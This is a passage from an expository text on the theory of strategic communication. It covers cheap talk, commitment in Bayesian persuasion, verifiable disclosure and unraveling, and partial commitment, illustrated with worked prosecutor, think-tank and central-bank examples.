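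- No quasiconcave function f that stays on or above the graph is lower than w. The posteriors under the best rule average out to μ, so f(μ) is at least the smallest value of f at those posteriors. That value is at least the payoff from the worst message, which is w(μ).

So w is the lowest quasiconcave function on or above the graph. A committed sender can connect any two points on the graph with a straight line, which gives the concave envelope. In cheap talk he can only use horizontal lines, because all his messages must give him the same payoff.

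The value of commitment is the gap between the envelopes, and it depends on the prior. If the lawmaker initially believes that reform 2 is good with probability μ below 3/4, the think tank earns 1 + 4μ/3 with commitment and 1 without it. The advantage grows towards 1 as μ approaches 3/4, but vanishes at 3/4 because the lawmaker is then willing to pass reform 2 without hearing anything. The prosecutor also gains most from commitment when the judge is almost ready to convict.

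### More options and finer choices

The think tank can use the same approach with more reforms. Suppose there are five, and it earns 1 if the first passes, 2 if the second passes, and so on up to 5. The benefit of each to the lawmaker is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and passing one costs her 0.7. The best of reforms 3, 4 and 5 has an expected benefit of 0.75, which covers the cost, while the better of reforms 4 and 5 has only 0.67. In the equilibrium that Lipnowski and Ravid construct, the think tank recommends the best of the top three 80 percent of the time and one of the three at random otherwise. This lowers the expected benefit of the recommended reform to exactly 0.7. When the think tank recommends reform 3, the lawmaker always passes it. She passes reform 4 75 percent of the time when it is recommended, and reform 5 60 percent of the time, so the think tank expects to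 earn 3 from each recommendation.

The sender doesn't need to add noise if the honest messages already give him the same payoff. A stockbroker who earns a fee on every trade wants his client to trade, whether she buys or sells. Suppose she holds 0.5 of an asset, her ideal holding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the fee is 0.05 per unit. The broker does best by telling her whether her ideal is above or below 0.5. She then moves to 0.7 or 0.3, stopping a little short of her new estimate because of the fee, and he earns 0.01 either way. She would gain from a lower fee, since the broker would tell her the same thing for less money.

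Likewise, a seller with two products who doesn't care which one a customer buys can name the better one. If the customer's values for the products and for buying nothing are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, naming the better product raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Lipnowski and Ravid show that commitment would not raise it further. Unlike the lawmaker, whose decision flips at a threshold, this customer becomes steadily more likely to buy as her estimate of a product's value rises.

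They also show that a single message can give a sender with state-independent preferences any payoff he could get from many rounds of two-way talk. The extra rounds may still help the receiver.

### When commitment is worth nothing

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost every prior, a sender with state-independent preferences either gets his favourite feasible outcome from cheap talk or would strictly gain from commitment. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2025) look for a similar test of whether the sender gains from commitment, without assuming state-independent preferences.

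A rule without randomization always sends the same message in a given state. They prove that, generically, commitment has no value exactly when some rule without randomization is optimal under full commitment. "Generically" means for all preferences except a set of measure zero, which leaves out coincidences such as two actions giving exactly the same payoff. They check separately that the result also holds for senders with state-independent preferences. The prosecutor does best by calling 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty, and the think tank does best by saying "reform 2" one time in three when reform 1 is good. Both randomize, so both value commitment.

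Suppose first that a rule without randomization is optimal. Generically, the receiver strictly prefers the action she takes after each message, so a slight change in her beliefs would not alter it. If in some state the sender preferred the action that follows a different message, he could commit to sending that message in that state with a small probability. The receiver's actions would stay the same and the sender would be better off, so the original rule would not be optimal. Therefore, in every state, the sender already gets his favourite of the actions that the messages lead to. He has no reason to deviate, so he can do equally well in cheap talk.

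The converse starts from a cheap-talk equilibrium that gives the sender his full-commitment payoff. Kamenica and Lin show that the receiver generically cannot be randomizing in it. If she were, both parties would have to be indifferent between the same two actions at the same belief. With three or more states, the sender could gain by splitting that belief into two others at which she is still indifferent but he is not. With only two states, there is generically no belief at which both are indifferent. So each message leads to a single action. The sender generically has a strict preference between any two actions in a given state, so all the messages he sends in that state must lead to the same action, and he can merge them into one.

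The adviser with the fixed bias values commitment even though his best rule reveals everything without randomizing. He is not a counterexample, because his game has a continuum of states and actions. Suppose θ and the receiver's action can take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser prefers the action 0.5 to 0.4 when θ is 0.4. He could commit to reporting "0.5" in a few of these cases, and the receiver would still choose 0.5, the available action closest to her estimate. Revealing everything is therefore no longer his best rule. In the continuous game, she would lower her action slightly, which removes his gain.

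Kamenica and Lin also show that, generically, a sender who needs to randomize to reach his best cheap-talk equilibrium would value commitment. The think tank is such a sender. The converse does not hold, since the prosecutor gains nothing from randomizing in cheap talk but gains a great deal from commitment.

Both results are compatible with commitment still having value if the law banned randomization. A committed prosecutor who could not randomize would reveal the truth and win 30 percent of cases instead of none. Kamenica and Lin also construct games in which commitment is worth a great deal and randomization almost nothing, and others in which the reverse is true.

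### How often this happens

Kamenica and Lin measure how common such cases are by treating each party's payoff from each action in each state as an independent number between 0 and 1. If the receiver has n actions, commitment has no value for at least 1/nⁿ of all possible preferences. As the number of states grows, the share converges to this lower bound, which is 1/4 with two actions, 1/27 with three and 1/256 with four.

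The bound comes from a strategy in which the sender asks for his favourite action in each state. The receiver takes the action he asks for if it is best for her on average across the states in which he asks for it. With random payoffs, this holds with probability 1/n for each of the n actions, so the probability that she always complies is at least 1/n^n. If she does, he gets everything he wants and has no use for commitment. With many states, this is almost the only way for commitment to be worthless.

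The figure is a share of a mathematical space, and payoffs in real conflicts of interest are not drawn independently at random. Commitment can also be worthless to the sender when the receiver learns nothing. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, the judge would convict everyone without any report, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from commitment.

### Why schools cap grades

Kamenica and Lin apply their result to a model in which schools grade students, and each student seeks a job with a different employer. An attribute of a student is relevant if the employer cares about it or if it affects how much the school values placing that student. A grading scheme is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade.

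A school can randomize grades without tossing coins. If 300 of its 1,000 students are strong, and employers hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong, the school would like to give the top grade to all the strong students and 300 of the weak ones. Any irrelevant attribute can decide which weak students get it. So in this model, a school generically gains from committing to a grading policy exactly when its ideal policy is unfair.

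The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business caps the average grade in a course at B+, and the university's law school fixes the share of students in each grade range. Kamenica and Lin infer from their theorem that a school with such a policy would ideally grade unfairly. They do not claim that it grades unfairly under the cap. They also mention other reasons for a cap, which weaken the inference. The school may want to stop professors who give high grades to avoid complaints, and a policy may help employers and schools agree on what a grade means.

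### Small changes in preferences

The equilibria in this section require the sender to be exactly indifferent between its messages, and the receiver has to know the sender's payoffs exactly. The news network cares four times as much about the first scandal as about the second, which makes its two messages equally good for it. With a weight of 4.1, it would always send the message that leads to estimates of 0.56 and 0.26, and with a weight of 3.9, it would always send the other one. If the audience knows only that the weight is between 3.9 and 4.1, it can learn about the network's preferences from the message but nothing about the scandals.

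In *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, Barton (2024) extends earlier work on this problem to games with finitely many actions. He finds that persuasion is generically impossible if the sender's preferences are state-independent but even slightly private. A sender with state-independent preferences cares how often the receiver takes each action, not in which state she takes it. He could always get the same payoff by sending messages at random with the same frequencies, so nothing the receiver does can make him strictly prefer to be informative. Even a slight private preference for one message therefore determines what he sends in every state.

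A little concern for the state can repair this. Suppose the think tank earns an extra 0.1 when the lawmaker passes the good reform. Its basic payoff from reform 2 is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.97 to 2.03, and only the think tank knows the figure. After hearing "reform 2", the lawmaker passes it with probability 0.547. When reform 1 is good, naming it is worth 1.1, so only the one think tank in three whose payoff from reform 2 is above 2.01 does better by naming reform 2. When reform 2 is good, naming it is worth at least 1.13 and naming reform 1 is worth only 1, so every think tank names reform 2. The lawmaker's posterior after "reform 2" is again 3/4, and she is willing to randomize. The think tank no longer has to randomize, because its private payoff determines which reform it names when reform 1 is good.

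The think tank's concern has to favor the good reform. Suppose it slightly preferred her to pass the bad one. Then whenever her responses made it indifferent between the messages when reform 1 is good, it would strictly prefer to say "reform 1" when reform 2 is good, and the equilibrium would collapse.

Steg and colleagues study games with two states in which the receiver knows the sender's preferences and they are close to state-independent. They prove that the sender's best cheap-talk payoff always survives for some range of nearby preferences, but only payoffs he could get without communicating survive for all of them. In the think tank's game, every payoff from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff, but only 0 and 1 survive. The payoffs in between require posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, so the think tank must use both messages in both states and be indifferent between them in both. The lawmaker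 can make it indifferent only by setting the ratio between her chances of passing the two reforms. Once the think tank's preferences differ slightly between states, the two states generally require different ratios. The best payoff also survived in the several three-state games that Steg and colleagues tried, but they have no proof that it always does.

In *Robust Communication*, Barton (2025) gives a test that works for any finite number of states. The test uses a line from each state to every message the sender uses in that state. An equilibrium can survive for some range of slight state-dependence exactly when these lines form no closed loop. When the think tank earns 1 and says "reform 1" only if it is true, there are three lines and no loop. When it names the good reform three times in four, the think tank also earns 1, but the four lines form a loop. The first equilibrium survives,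 and it is the one in which the lawmaker gains from listening.

Steg and colleagues report that *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) keeps the sender's preferences fixed and gives the receiver a tiny amount of private information. An equilibrium that is best for the sender then survives only if it is uninformative or sometimes reveals a state completely, as the message "reform 1" does.

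Barton finds that empathy for the receiver preserves communication when the sender wants to push the receiver to extremes, like a broker who wants large trades in either direction. But it can destroy communication when an insurance broker sells policies with rising levels of cover and prefers to sell the expensive ones. To persuade a customer, this broker must let her risk a costly mistake. An empathetic broker will not do this, which leaves only a babbling equilibrium that is worse for both. A slight dislike of lying preserves only simple patterns of communication, in which the sender lies in just one state or only one message is ever a lie. Barton finds that a slight version of verifiable disclosure preserves the most, namely every equilibrium without a loop. In this version, the sender can make vague statements about the state that carry a little credibility.

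## What changes when the sender's claims can be proved?

Suppose the prosecutor always has a laboratory report that settles whether the defendant is guilty. He can show it to the judge or withhold it, but he cannot forge one. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor shows the report and wins. If the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor withholds it, but the judge knows he has it, infers that it shows innocence, and acquits. The prosecutor wins only the 30 percent of cases in which the defendant is guilty, and every verdict is correct.

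No other outcome is an equilibrium. If the judge convicted after silence, the prosecutor would stay silent about every innocent defendant, so the probability of guilt after silence could not exceed the prior of 0.3. She therefore acquits after silence, and he proves guilt whenever he can.

### Why silence unravels

The same reasoning works when the state has many values. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot legally lie on the label, but he may leave it blank or write something vague.

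Suppose buyers assumed that a blank box held 50 apples, the average if every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Every seller with more than 50 would then label his box, so blank boxes would hold at most 50 apples and 25 on average. Sellers with more than 25 would label theirs next, followed by sellers with more than 12, and so on until only empty boxes were blank. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers would take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

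Grossman stresses that buyers can reach this conclusion without any experience of the seller, as long as they understand the seller's incentives. The result also holds without competition, since buyers are just as suspicious of a monopolist. He concludes that if sellers cannot lie and can disclose for free, a consumer law that also forces them to disclose adds nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result differently. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can make any true statement about them. He earns a commission, and the customer buys more when her estimate of the product's quality is higher. He could always reveal all the data, so in equilibrium her estimate after his report is never lower than the estimate the full data would give her. But both estimates have the same average, her prior estimate, so they must be equal in every case. He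 has therefore hidden nothing that matters to her.

Babbling also disappears when claims can be proved. Milgrom notes a Nash equilibrium in which the customer resolves to ignore every report, however precise, and the salesman reports nothing useful. He rules it out by requiring her to act in her own interest after any report, including one she did not expect. The same requirement does not rule out babbling in cheap talk, because an unexpected message may be noise, whereas a proof is informative whatever the sender's reason for showing it.

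The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, show that if the sender has state-independent preferences and can prove any state, a fully revealing equilibrium exists whatever the receiver's preferences. In this equilibrium, the receiver assumes each message comes from the worst state for the sender that is consistent with the message, so the sender does best to prove the true state. This holds even if the sender can only prove the exact state or say nothing. Full revelation is the only equilibrium if the sender strictly gains from every improvement in the receiver's beliefs.

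The adviser doesn't fit these conditions, because the action he wants depends on θ and he can find the receiver's estimate too high. He still reveals everything. Suppose he can prove θ or stay silent, and the receiver chooses some action a after silence. With a bias of 0.12, he prefers a to the action θ only if a lies between θ and θ + 0.24, so every adviser who gains from silence has a θ below a. The average θ among silent advisers is then also below a, and the receiver would lower her action. This holds for any a, so no group of advisers stays silent in equilibrium.

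| Example | Outcome | Cheap talk | Provable claims | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Probability of conviction | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Judge | Probability of a just verdict | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Adviser | Expected loss | 0.0496 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Adviser's receiver | Expected loss | 0.0352 | 0 | 0 |

The adviser does just as well with proof as with commitment. The prosecutor also gains from proof, but only half as much as he would from commitment, and the judge would rather he had proof than commitment.

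### When proof is costly

Unraveling requires that the sender has the evidence, that the receiver knows he has it, that disclosure is free, and that the receiver is suspicious of silence and knows which way the sender wants to push her. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, cites earlier work on cases where these conditions fail. Verrecchia (1983) studied senders who pay to disclose, Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied receivers who are unsure what evidence the sender has, and Seidmann and Winter (1997) studied senders whose direction of bias depends on what they know.

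Suppose a seller's product is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and proving that value costs him c. Buyers pay what they estimate the product is worth. If sellers with values below some threshold t stay silent, buyers pay t/2 for an unproven product. A seller at the threshold earns the same whether or not he proves the product's value, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

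When proof is costly, silence still lowers the buyer's estimate of the value, but the buyer need not assume the lowest possible one. A seller with a value of 0.15 stays silent because the higher price from disclosing it would not cover the cost of proof.

Sellers as a group would be better off if proof were impossible. Buyers pay 0.5 on average whatever they learn, because their estimates average out to the prior mean. When proof costs 0.1, four in five sellers pay for it, which leaves sellers with 0.42 on average. Those who pay do so only because buyers would otherwise group them with worse sellers.

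Grossman considers what a seller can do when proof is too expensive. A car's build quality may be hard to demonstrate, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. The seller can offer a warranty that covers the buyer's whole loss from a breakdown, so that she doesn't care how good the car is, and charge the highest price she would accept for a car that is certain to work. She knows that this contract leaves her no better off than buying nothing, and that any other contract the seller prefers would leave her worse off than that. She therefore turns down a weaker warranty, and even the seller of a bad car offers the full one. This assumes that the buyer dislikes risk and cannot affect the chance of a breakdown.

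### When the evidence may not exist

In Milgrom's game, the customer can in effect check whether the sender has reported everything he knows. Milgrom suggested relaxing this by making the amount of data the sender has random and unverifiable. Dye, and then Jung and Kwon, studied a version in which the sender either has proof of the state or has nothing, and cannot prove that he has nothing.

Let the value again be uniform on [0, 1], and let proof exist with probability p, whatever the value. A sender with proof shows it if the value is above a threshold t. After silence, the receiver weighs two possibilities. With probability 1 − p there is no proof, and the average value is ½. With probability pt he has proof of a value below t, and the average is t/2. Her estimate is

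[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A sender whose value is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so this estimate equals t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If proof exists with probability p = 0.75, then √(1 − p) is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. Of 1,000 senders, 250 have no proof, and their average value is 1/2. Another 250 hide proof of a value below 1/3, and their average value is 1/6. The 500 silent senders together average 1/3, which is what the receiver estimates. The remaining 500 show their proof.

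Senders who hide bad news gain at the expense of senders with no evidence to show, who receive 1/3 although their average value is 1/2. If the receiver loses the square of her error, as in the adviser example, her expected loss is 0.037. It would be 0.021 if every sender showed the evidence he had, and 0.083 if none did.

| Probability that proof exists | Threshold | Share of senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding proof |
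|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Disclosure becomes complete only slowly as p, the share of senders who have proof, rises to 1. The share who stay silent is exactly √(1 − p), so when one sender in a hundred lacks proof, ten in a hundred say nothing. Nine of those ten have proof, and can withhold it because the receiver can't tell them from the one who has none.

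The prosecutor wins fewer convictions when he may lack proof. If his laboratory report exists in only three cases out of four, he proves guilt in 22.5 percent of cases. In the rest he stays silent, and the judge acquits because the probability of guilt after silence is just under 10 percent.

### Why senders prefer receivers who expect little evidence

The prosecutor wants the judge to think that proof is rare. If the prior changes so that 700 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, the judge would convict without any report. The prosecutor still shows proof of guilt and hides proof of innocence. If the judge thinks proof exists in half of all cases, she expects silence in 350 guilty cases and 300 innocent ones, so she convicts when he is silent. If she thinks it exists in three quarters of cases, she expects silence in 175 guilty cases and 300 innocent ones, so she acquits.

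Rappoport proves a general version of this for a receiver who chooses a number and a sender who always wants it higher. His model allows for many kinds of evidence, such as DNA, witnesses and alibis, so it isn't obvious what "more evidence" means. A prosecutor with a DNA match can pass for one without it by leaving it out. In his definition, a change in the receiver's belief makes her expect more evidence if, whenever one type of sender can pass for another in this way, the change raises the probability of the first type relative to the second. She then chooses a lower number, whatever evidence the sender actually has and whatever her preferences are. Conversely, if a change in belief lowers her choice in all these cases, it must make her expect more evidence.

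The theorem concerns the receiver's best equilibrium, which gives her as much as she could get by committing in advance to her responses. Rappoport connects it to the "CSI effect" in criminal trials. He cites a 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, which found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor who understood this would try to keep them off the jury.

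He also considers an entrepreneur who gathers evidence over time and can talk to an investor early or wait until she decides. If the evidence at any point reveals which investigations came before it, as the results of a performance test show that somebody first built a prototype, the investor never gains from the early conversation, whatever her preferences and prior. Otherwise, she can gain from it under some preferences and priors.

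### When scepticism has no clear direction

Silence unravels because the receiver knows what the worst news would be. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) describe a centrist politician who wants to be re-elected and knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the times. The voter gets 1 from the challenger who suits the times, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If he says nothing and she still thinks the two states equally likely, either challenger is worth 0.5 to her, so she keeps him. If he proves either state, she elects the suitable challenger.

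In another equilibrium, the incumbent reveals the truth because the voter reads silence as strong evidence for one particular side. This equilibrium is better for her, but it is hard to see why she would read silence that way, since he has the same reason to keep quiet in both states. Gieczewski and Titova test equilibria by asking whether some group of sender types could announce a joint deviation that would benefit all of them if the receiver understood it correctly. Here the incumbent could announce that he gains from silence in either state, so she should learn nothing from it. Only the equilibrium in which he says nothing passes. In this case, being able to prove the truth leaves the voter no better informed than cheap talk would.

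Evidence may also be too coarse to prove everything the receiver needs to know. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives an example in which half of the applicants for a job are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. A degree proves that an applicant has one of the two skills, but not which one. Every applicant values a finance job at 2 and an accounting job at 1. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one, so it rejects an applicant who shows only the degree. It also rejects anyone who claims a skill without showing a degree.

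A degree and a request can work together. An analyst shows his degree and asks for finance. An accountant shows his and asks for accounting half the time and finance the other half. The firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting applicants who ask for finance, and it hires half of them, so either request gives a skilled applicant an expected payoff of 1. This is the same solution as in the think tank's cheap-talk example, except that the degree keeps out unskilled applicants.

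### Receivers who trust silence too much

All these arguments assume that receivers draw the right inference from silence, but in experiments many do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game and recorded their beliefs as well as their choices. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least until they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average, so their silence looks more like a sensible response to trusting receivers than a mistake.

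A small amount of trust is enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose that a sender always has proof of a value between 0 and 1, and that a share s of receivers take silence at face value and estimate ½. The others know that silent senders have values below t, so they estimate t/2. The threshold is where the average estimate after silence equals t:

½s + (1 − s) × t/2 = t, so t = s / (1 + s).

If half of the receivers are trusting, the threshold is 1/3, the same as when all receivers are sceptical but a quarter of senders have no proof. But here the whole loss falls on the trusting receivers, because the sceptical ones correctly estimate the average value of silent senders, which is 1/6.

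Receivers' scepticism also seems to depend on whether they like the conclusion it leads to. In the experiment in Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism*, receivers were less sceptical when a sceptical reading of the message reflected badly on them than when the subject was neutral. When a sceptical reading flattered them, they were no more sceptical than in the neutral case.

### When proof can replace commitment

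Unraveling also depends on the sender gaining from every small improvement in the receiver's estimate. Milgrom's customer buys a little more each time her estimate rises, but a judge can only convict or acquit, so a small improvement may not change the verdict. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study receivers who, like the judge, choose from a finite list of actions. They ask when a sender who can only make true statements does as well as one with full commitment, assuming the sender's preferences do not depend on the state.

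Suppose a forensic test gives every defendant a score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the guilty are exactly those who score 0.7 or more. The prosecutor knows the score and can prove any true statement about it. Whenever the score is at least 0.4, he proves that it is and nothing more. Half of the defendants who score at least 0.4 are guilty, so the judge convicts, and he wins 60 percent of cases, just as he would with commitment. He has no reason to prove that a defendant scored 0.9, since the judge convicts anyway. He cannot prove the same statement about a defendant who scored 0.3, because it would be false.

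The game has other equilibria. If the judge reads "at least 0.4" as meaning exactly 0.4, as Grossman's buyers would, the prosecutor wins only by proving a score of 0.7 or more, which happens in 30 percent of cases. Titova and Zhang show that a fully revealing equilibrium always exists, so provable claims make the commitment payoff possible but don't guarantee it.

They prove that the sender can reach his full-commitment payoff exactly when some optimal outcome under commitment meets two conditions. It must lead to a single action in each state, and it must give the sender at least what he would get by proving the state, since otherwise he would prove it. If the states form a continuum and no single state has positive probability, some optimal outcome always meets the first condition. If there are also only two actions, one of these outcomes meets the second condition too, as in the test-score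 example.

With three actions, the second test can fail. Suppose a job candidate's ability is uniform on [0, 1]. An employer gives him a junior post if she expects his ability to be at least 0.6 and a senior post if she expects at least 0.9. The junior post is worth 1 to him and the senior post 1.1. If he could commit before learning his ability, he would report only whether it was above 0.2. Candidates above that line average 0.6, so he would get a junior post 80 percent of the time. But if he learns that his ability is 0.9 or higher, he prefers to prove it and take the senior post. Without those candidates in the pool, the employer is no longer willing to hire the rest.

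The original prosecutor fails the other test because, with only two states, his best rule has to randomize when the defendant is innocent. Without commitment he would always choose the message that leads to a conviction, and no true statement about an innocent defendant would do that. He does better if he can describe cases more finely. Suppose innocent defendants fall into five grades, each 14 percent of all cases, and he can prove which grade a defendant is in. He can then pool two of the grades with the guilty by proving only that the defendant is in one of those three groups. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3/0.58, or about 0.52, and he wins 58 percent of cases. Titova and Zhang prove that with two actions the shortfall from the commitment payoff vanishes as the probability of each state goes to zero. As the grades get finer, the share of just verdicts in this equilibrium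 also falls towards 70 percent, the same as with no report.

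## What if the sender can sometimes secretly override the announced rule?

Without proof, the prosecutor wins 60 percent of his cases if he can commit and none if he cannot. Many real senders usually follow their announced procedure but sometimes give in to temptation. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) places such senders on the same scale as Frechette's ball game, from cheap talk at x = 0 to full commitment at x = 1. The announced rule produces the message with probability x, and otherwise the sender overrides the rule. The receiver knows x but cannot tell which has happened.

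Lipnowski and colleagues interpret x as the strength of an institution, such as a central bank that may or may not resist government pressure. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, point out that x can also be the probability that the sender is not an opportunist who would override the rule if he could. Nobody catches false reports in this model, so the sender faces no penalty for overriding. He also has no other evidence to choose from, unlike the senders in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), who can privately run extra tests.

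### How much credibility the prosecutor needs

A prosecutor who overrides his rule always says "guilty". Suppose the rule itself says "guilty" of every guilty defendant and of a fraction y of the innocent ones. An innocent defendant then gets a "guilty" report with probability (1 − x) + xy. As under full commitment, the judge convicts only if this probability is at most 3/7, so

(1 − x) + xy ≤ 3/7, which gives y ≤ 1 − 4/(7x).

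If x is 0.8, he can set y at 2/7. Of 700 innocent defendants, he overrides the rule for 140 and reports them all as guilty. The rule reports 160 of the other 560 as guilty. The total is 300, the same as under full commitment, because he makes up for the overrides by announcing a more honest rule. He still wins 60 percent of cases.

At x = 4/7, y is 0 and the announced rule is completely truthful, so the prosecutor cannot make it any more honest when x is lower. If x is 0.55, the judge hears "guilty" about 300 guilty defendants and at least 315 innocent ones, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0 as soon as x drops below 4/7.

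A more complicated rule would not help. Consider all the messages that give him the best chance of a conviction. He sends one of them whenever he overrides, so together they reach at least a share 1 − x of innocent defendants. Even if they also reach every guilty defendant, the average probability of guilt after them is at most

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − x)),

which is below one half when x is below 4/7. The judge must therefore acquit after at least one of these messages. Since they all give the same chance of a conviction, that chance is zero.

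For a prior μ and a conviction threshold q, the same argument gives a minimum x of (q − μ) / (q(1 − μ)). A prosecutor with weaker cases needs more credibility. With q = 1/2, x must be at least 8/9 if 10 percent of defendants are guilty, but only 2/11 if 45 percent are. If 30 percent are guilty, the judge reaches the just verdict in 70 percent of cases whether x is above or below the minimum, so she neither gains nor loses when the prosecutor becomes less credible.

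Overriding matters only when the defendant is innocent, because the rule already reports every guilty defendant as guilty. An office that resisted pressure only in innocent cases would therefore serve the prosecutor as well as one that always resisted it. An earlier version of the paper, *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2019), lets x vary with the state and finds something similar for a sender who addresses a large public. If the sender can pay for credibility separately in each state, he makes the institution immune to pressure when the news is bad and fully open to it otherwise.

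All of this assumes that the judge knows x. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes imperfect enforcement of an announced policy from the receiver's difficulty in seeing what the policy is. The override model includes only the first problem. If the judge thought x was 0.8 when it was really 0.5, the prosecutor could announce the rule with y = 2/7 and she would convict after every "guilty". He would win 75 percent of cases, but only 55 percent of verdicts would be just, fewer than if she had ignored him.

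### A firm that gains from a weaker central bank

The judge never benefits when the prosecutor loses credibility, but some receivers do. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, a small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and −1/4 in a bad one, and no investment earns 0. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it thinks the economy is good with probability at least 3/4, a small one if the probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and none if it is below 1/4. The leader gets 2 from a large investment, 1 from a small one and 0 from none. He asks the central bank for a report, but may secretly influence what it says.

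With no report, the firm makes a small investment and expects to earn 1/4. Under full commitment, the leader's best rule reports the true state three times in four. The firm then believes the economy is good with probability 3/4 after "good" and 1/4 after "bad", so it makes a large investment after "good" and a small one after "bad". The average investment is 1.5, but the firm still expects to earn 1/4.

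Suppose x falls to 2/3 and the leader announces the same rule. Because he always sends "good" when he overrides the bank, the firm's belief after "good" falls to 5/8, too low for a large investment. He can restore it to 3/4 by announcing a fully honest rule. The firm then makes a large investment after "good", which it hears two thirds of the time. After "bad" it knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. The average investment is 4/3, and the firm expects to earn 1/3.

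| Credibility x | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The firm gains because the leader has to stop hiding bad news. At x = 3/4, his announced rule never reports a bad economy as good, but it still reports a third of good economies as bad. Those misreported good economies keep the firm's belief after "bad" at 1/4, just high enough for a small investment. When x is lower, the leader has to report more of them as good to make "good" believable, so some of his bad reports become worse news and the firm can avoid more losses. At x = 2/3, he has to report every good economy as good.

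Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. It cannot help the judge, because the prosecutor's "innocent" report already proves innocence and he has no bad news left to reveal. They prove that, barring coincidences in the receiver's payoffs, productive mistrust occurs at some prior unless the sender is like the prosecutor whenever only two states are possible. Such a sender can always do best with messages that either reveal the state or lead to his favourite outcome.

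### The capped value function

Lipnowski and colleagues solve the model in general by combining the envelopes for commitment and cheap talk. They divide the messages into those the sender uses when he overrides the rule and those sent only when the rule is followed. The override messages must all give him the same payoff, as in cheap talk, so the quasiconcave envelope gives the best payoff he can get from them.

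The rule can also send messages that the sender would never choose himself, such as "innocent". These messages can give him different payoffs, as under full commitment, but none can give him more than he gets by overriding, or he would send that message when he overrode. So his payoff as a function of the receiver's belief has to be capped at the override payoff before taking its concave envelope.

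Let γ be the receiver's average posterior after the override messages, β her average posterior after the others, and k the probability of the others. The sender's best payoff is the largest value of

k × (concave envelope of the capped graph at β) + (1 − k) × (quasiconcave envelope at γ),

subject to two conditions:

- The posteriors average to the prior, so kβ + (1 − k)γ = μ.
- In every state θ, (1 − k)γ(θ) ≥ (1 − x)μ(θ). The override messages must appear in each state at least as often as the sender overrides there.

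For the prosecutor, γ = 0.5, β = 0 and k = 0.4. The second condition for an innocent defendant is 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ (1 − x) × 0.7, which again gives x ≥ 4/7.

The cap matters in an example from the 2019 version. Suppose the firm can also make a very large investment, worth ten times as much to the leader as a large one, but will do so only if it is certain that the economy is good. With full commitment, the leader reveals the truth and gets the equivalent of five large investments on average. If x is even slightly below 1, no message can make the firm certain, because he would also send that message in a bad economy whenever he could override the rule. The cap falls to the value of one large investment, and his average payoff falls to three quarters of that value.

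### Sudden drops in the sender's payoff

More credibility never hurts the sender, because he can announce a rule that sometimes imitates his overrides. But his payoff often rises in jumps. The think tank in the earlier example earns 5/3 when x is at least 2/3, and only 1, its best payoff from cheap talk, when x is lower. At exactly 2/3, it announces an honest rule and says "reform 2" whenever it overrides, so a lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is 3/4 sure that reform 2 is good.

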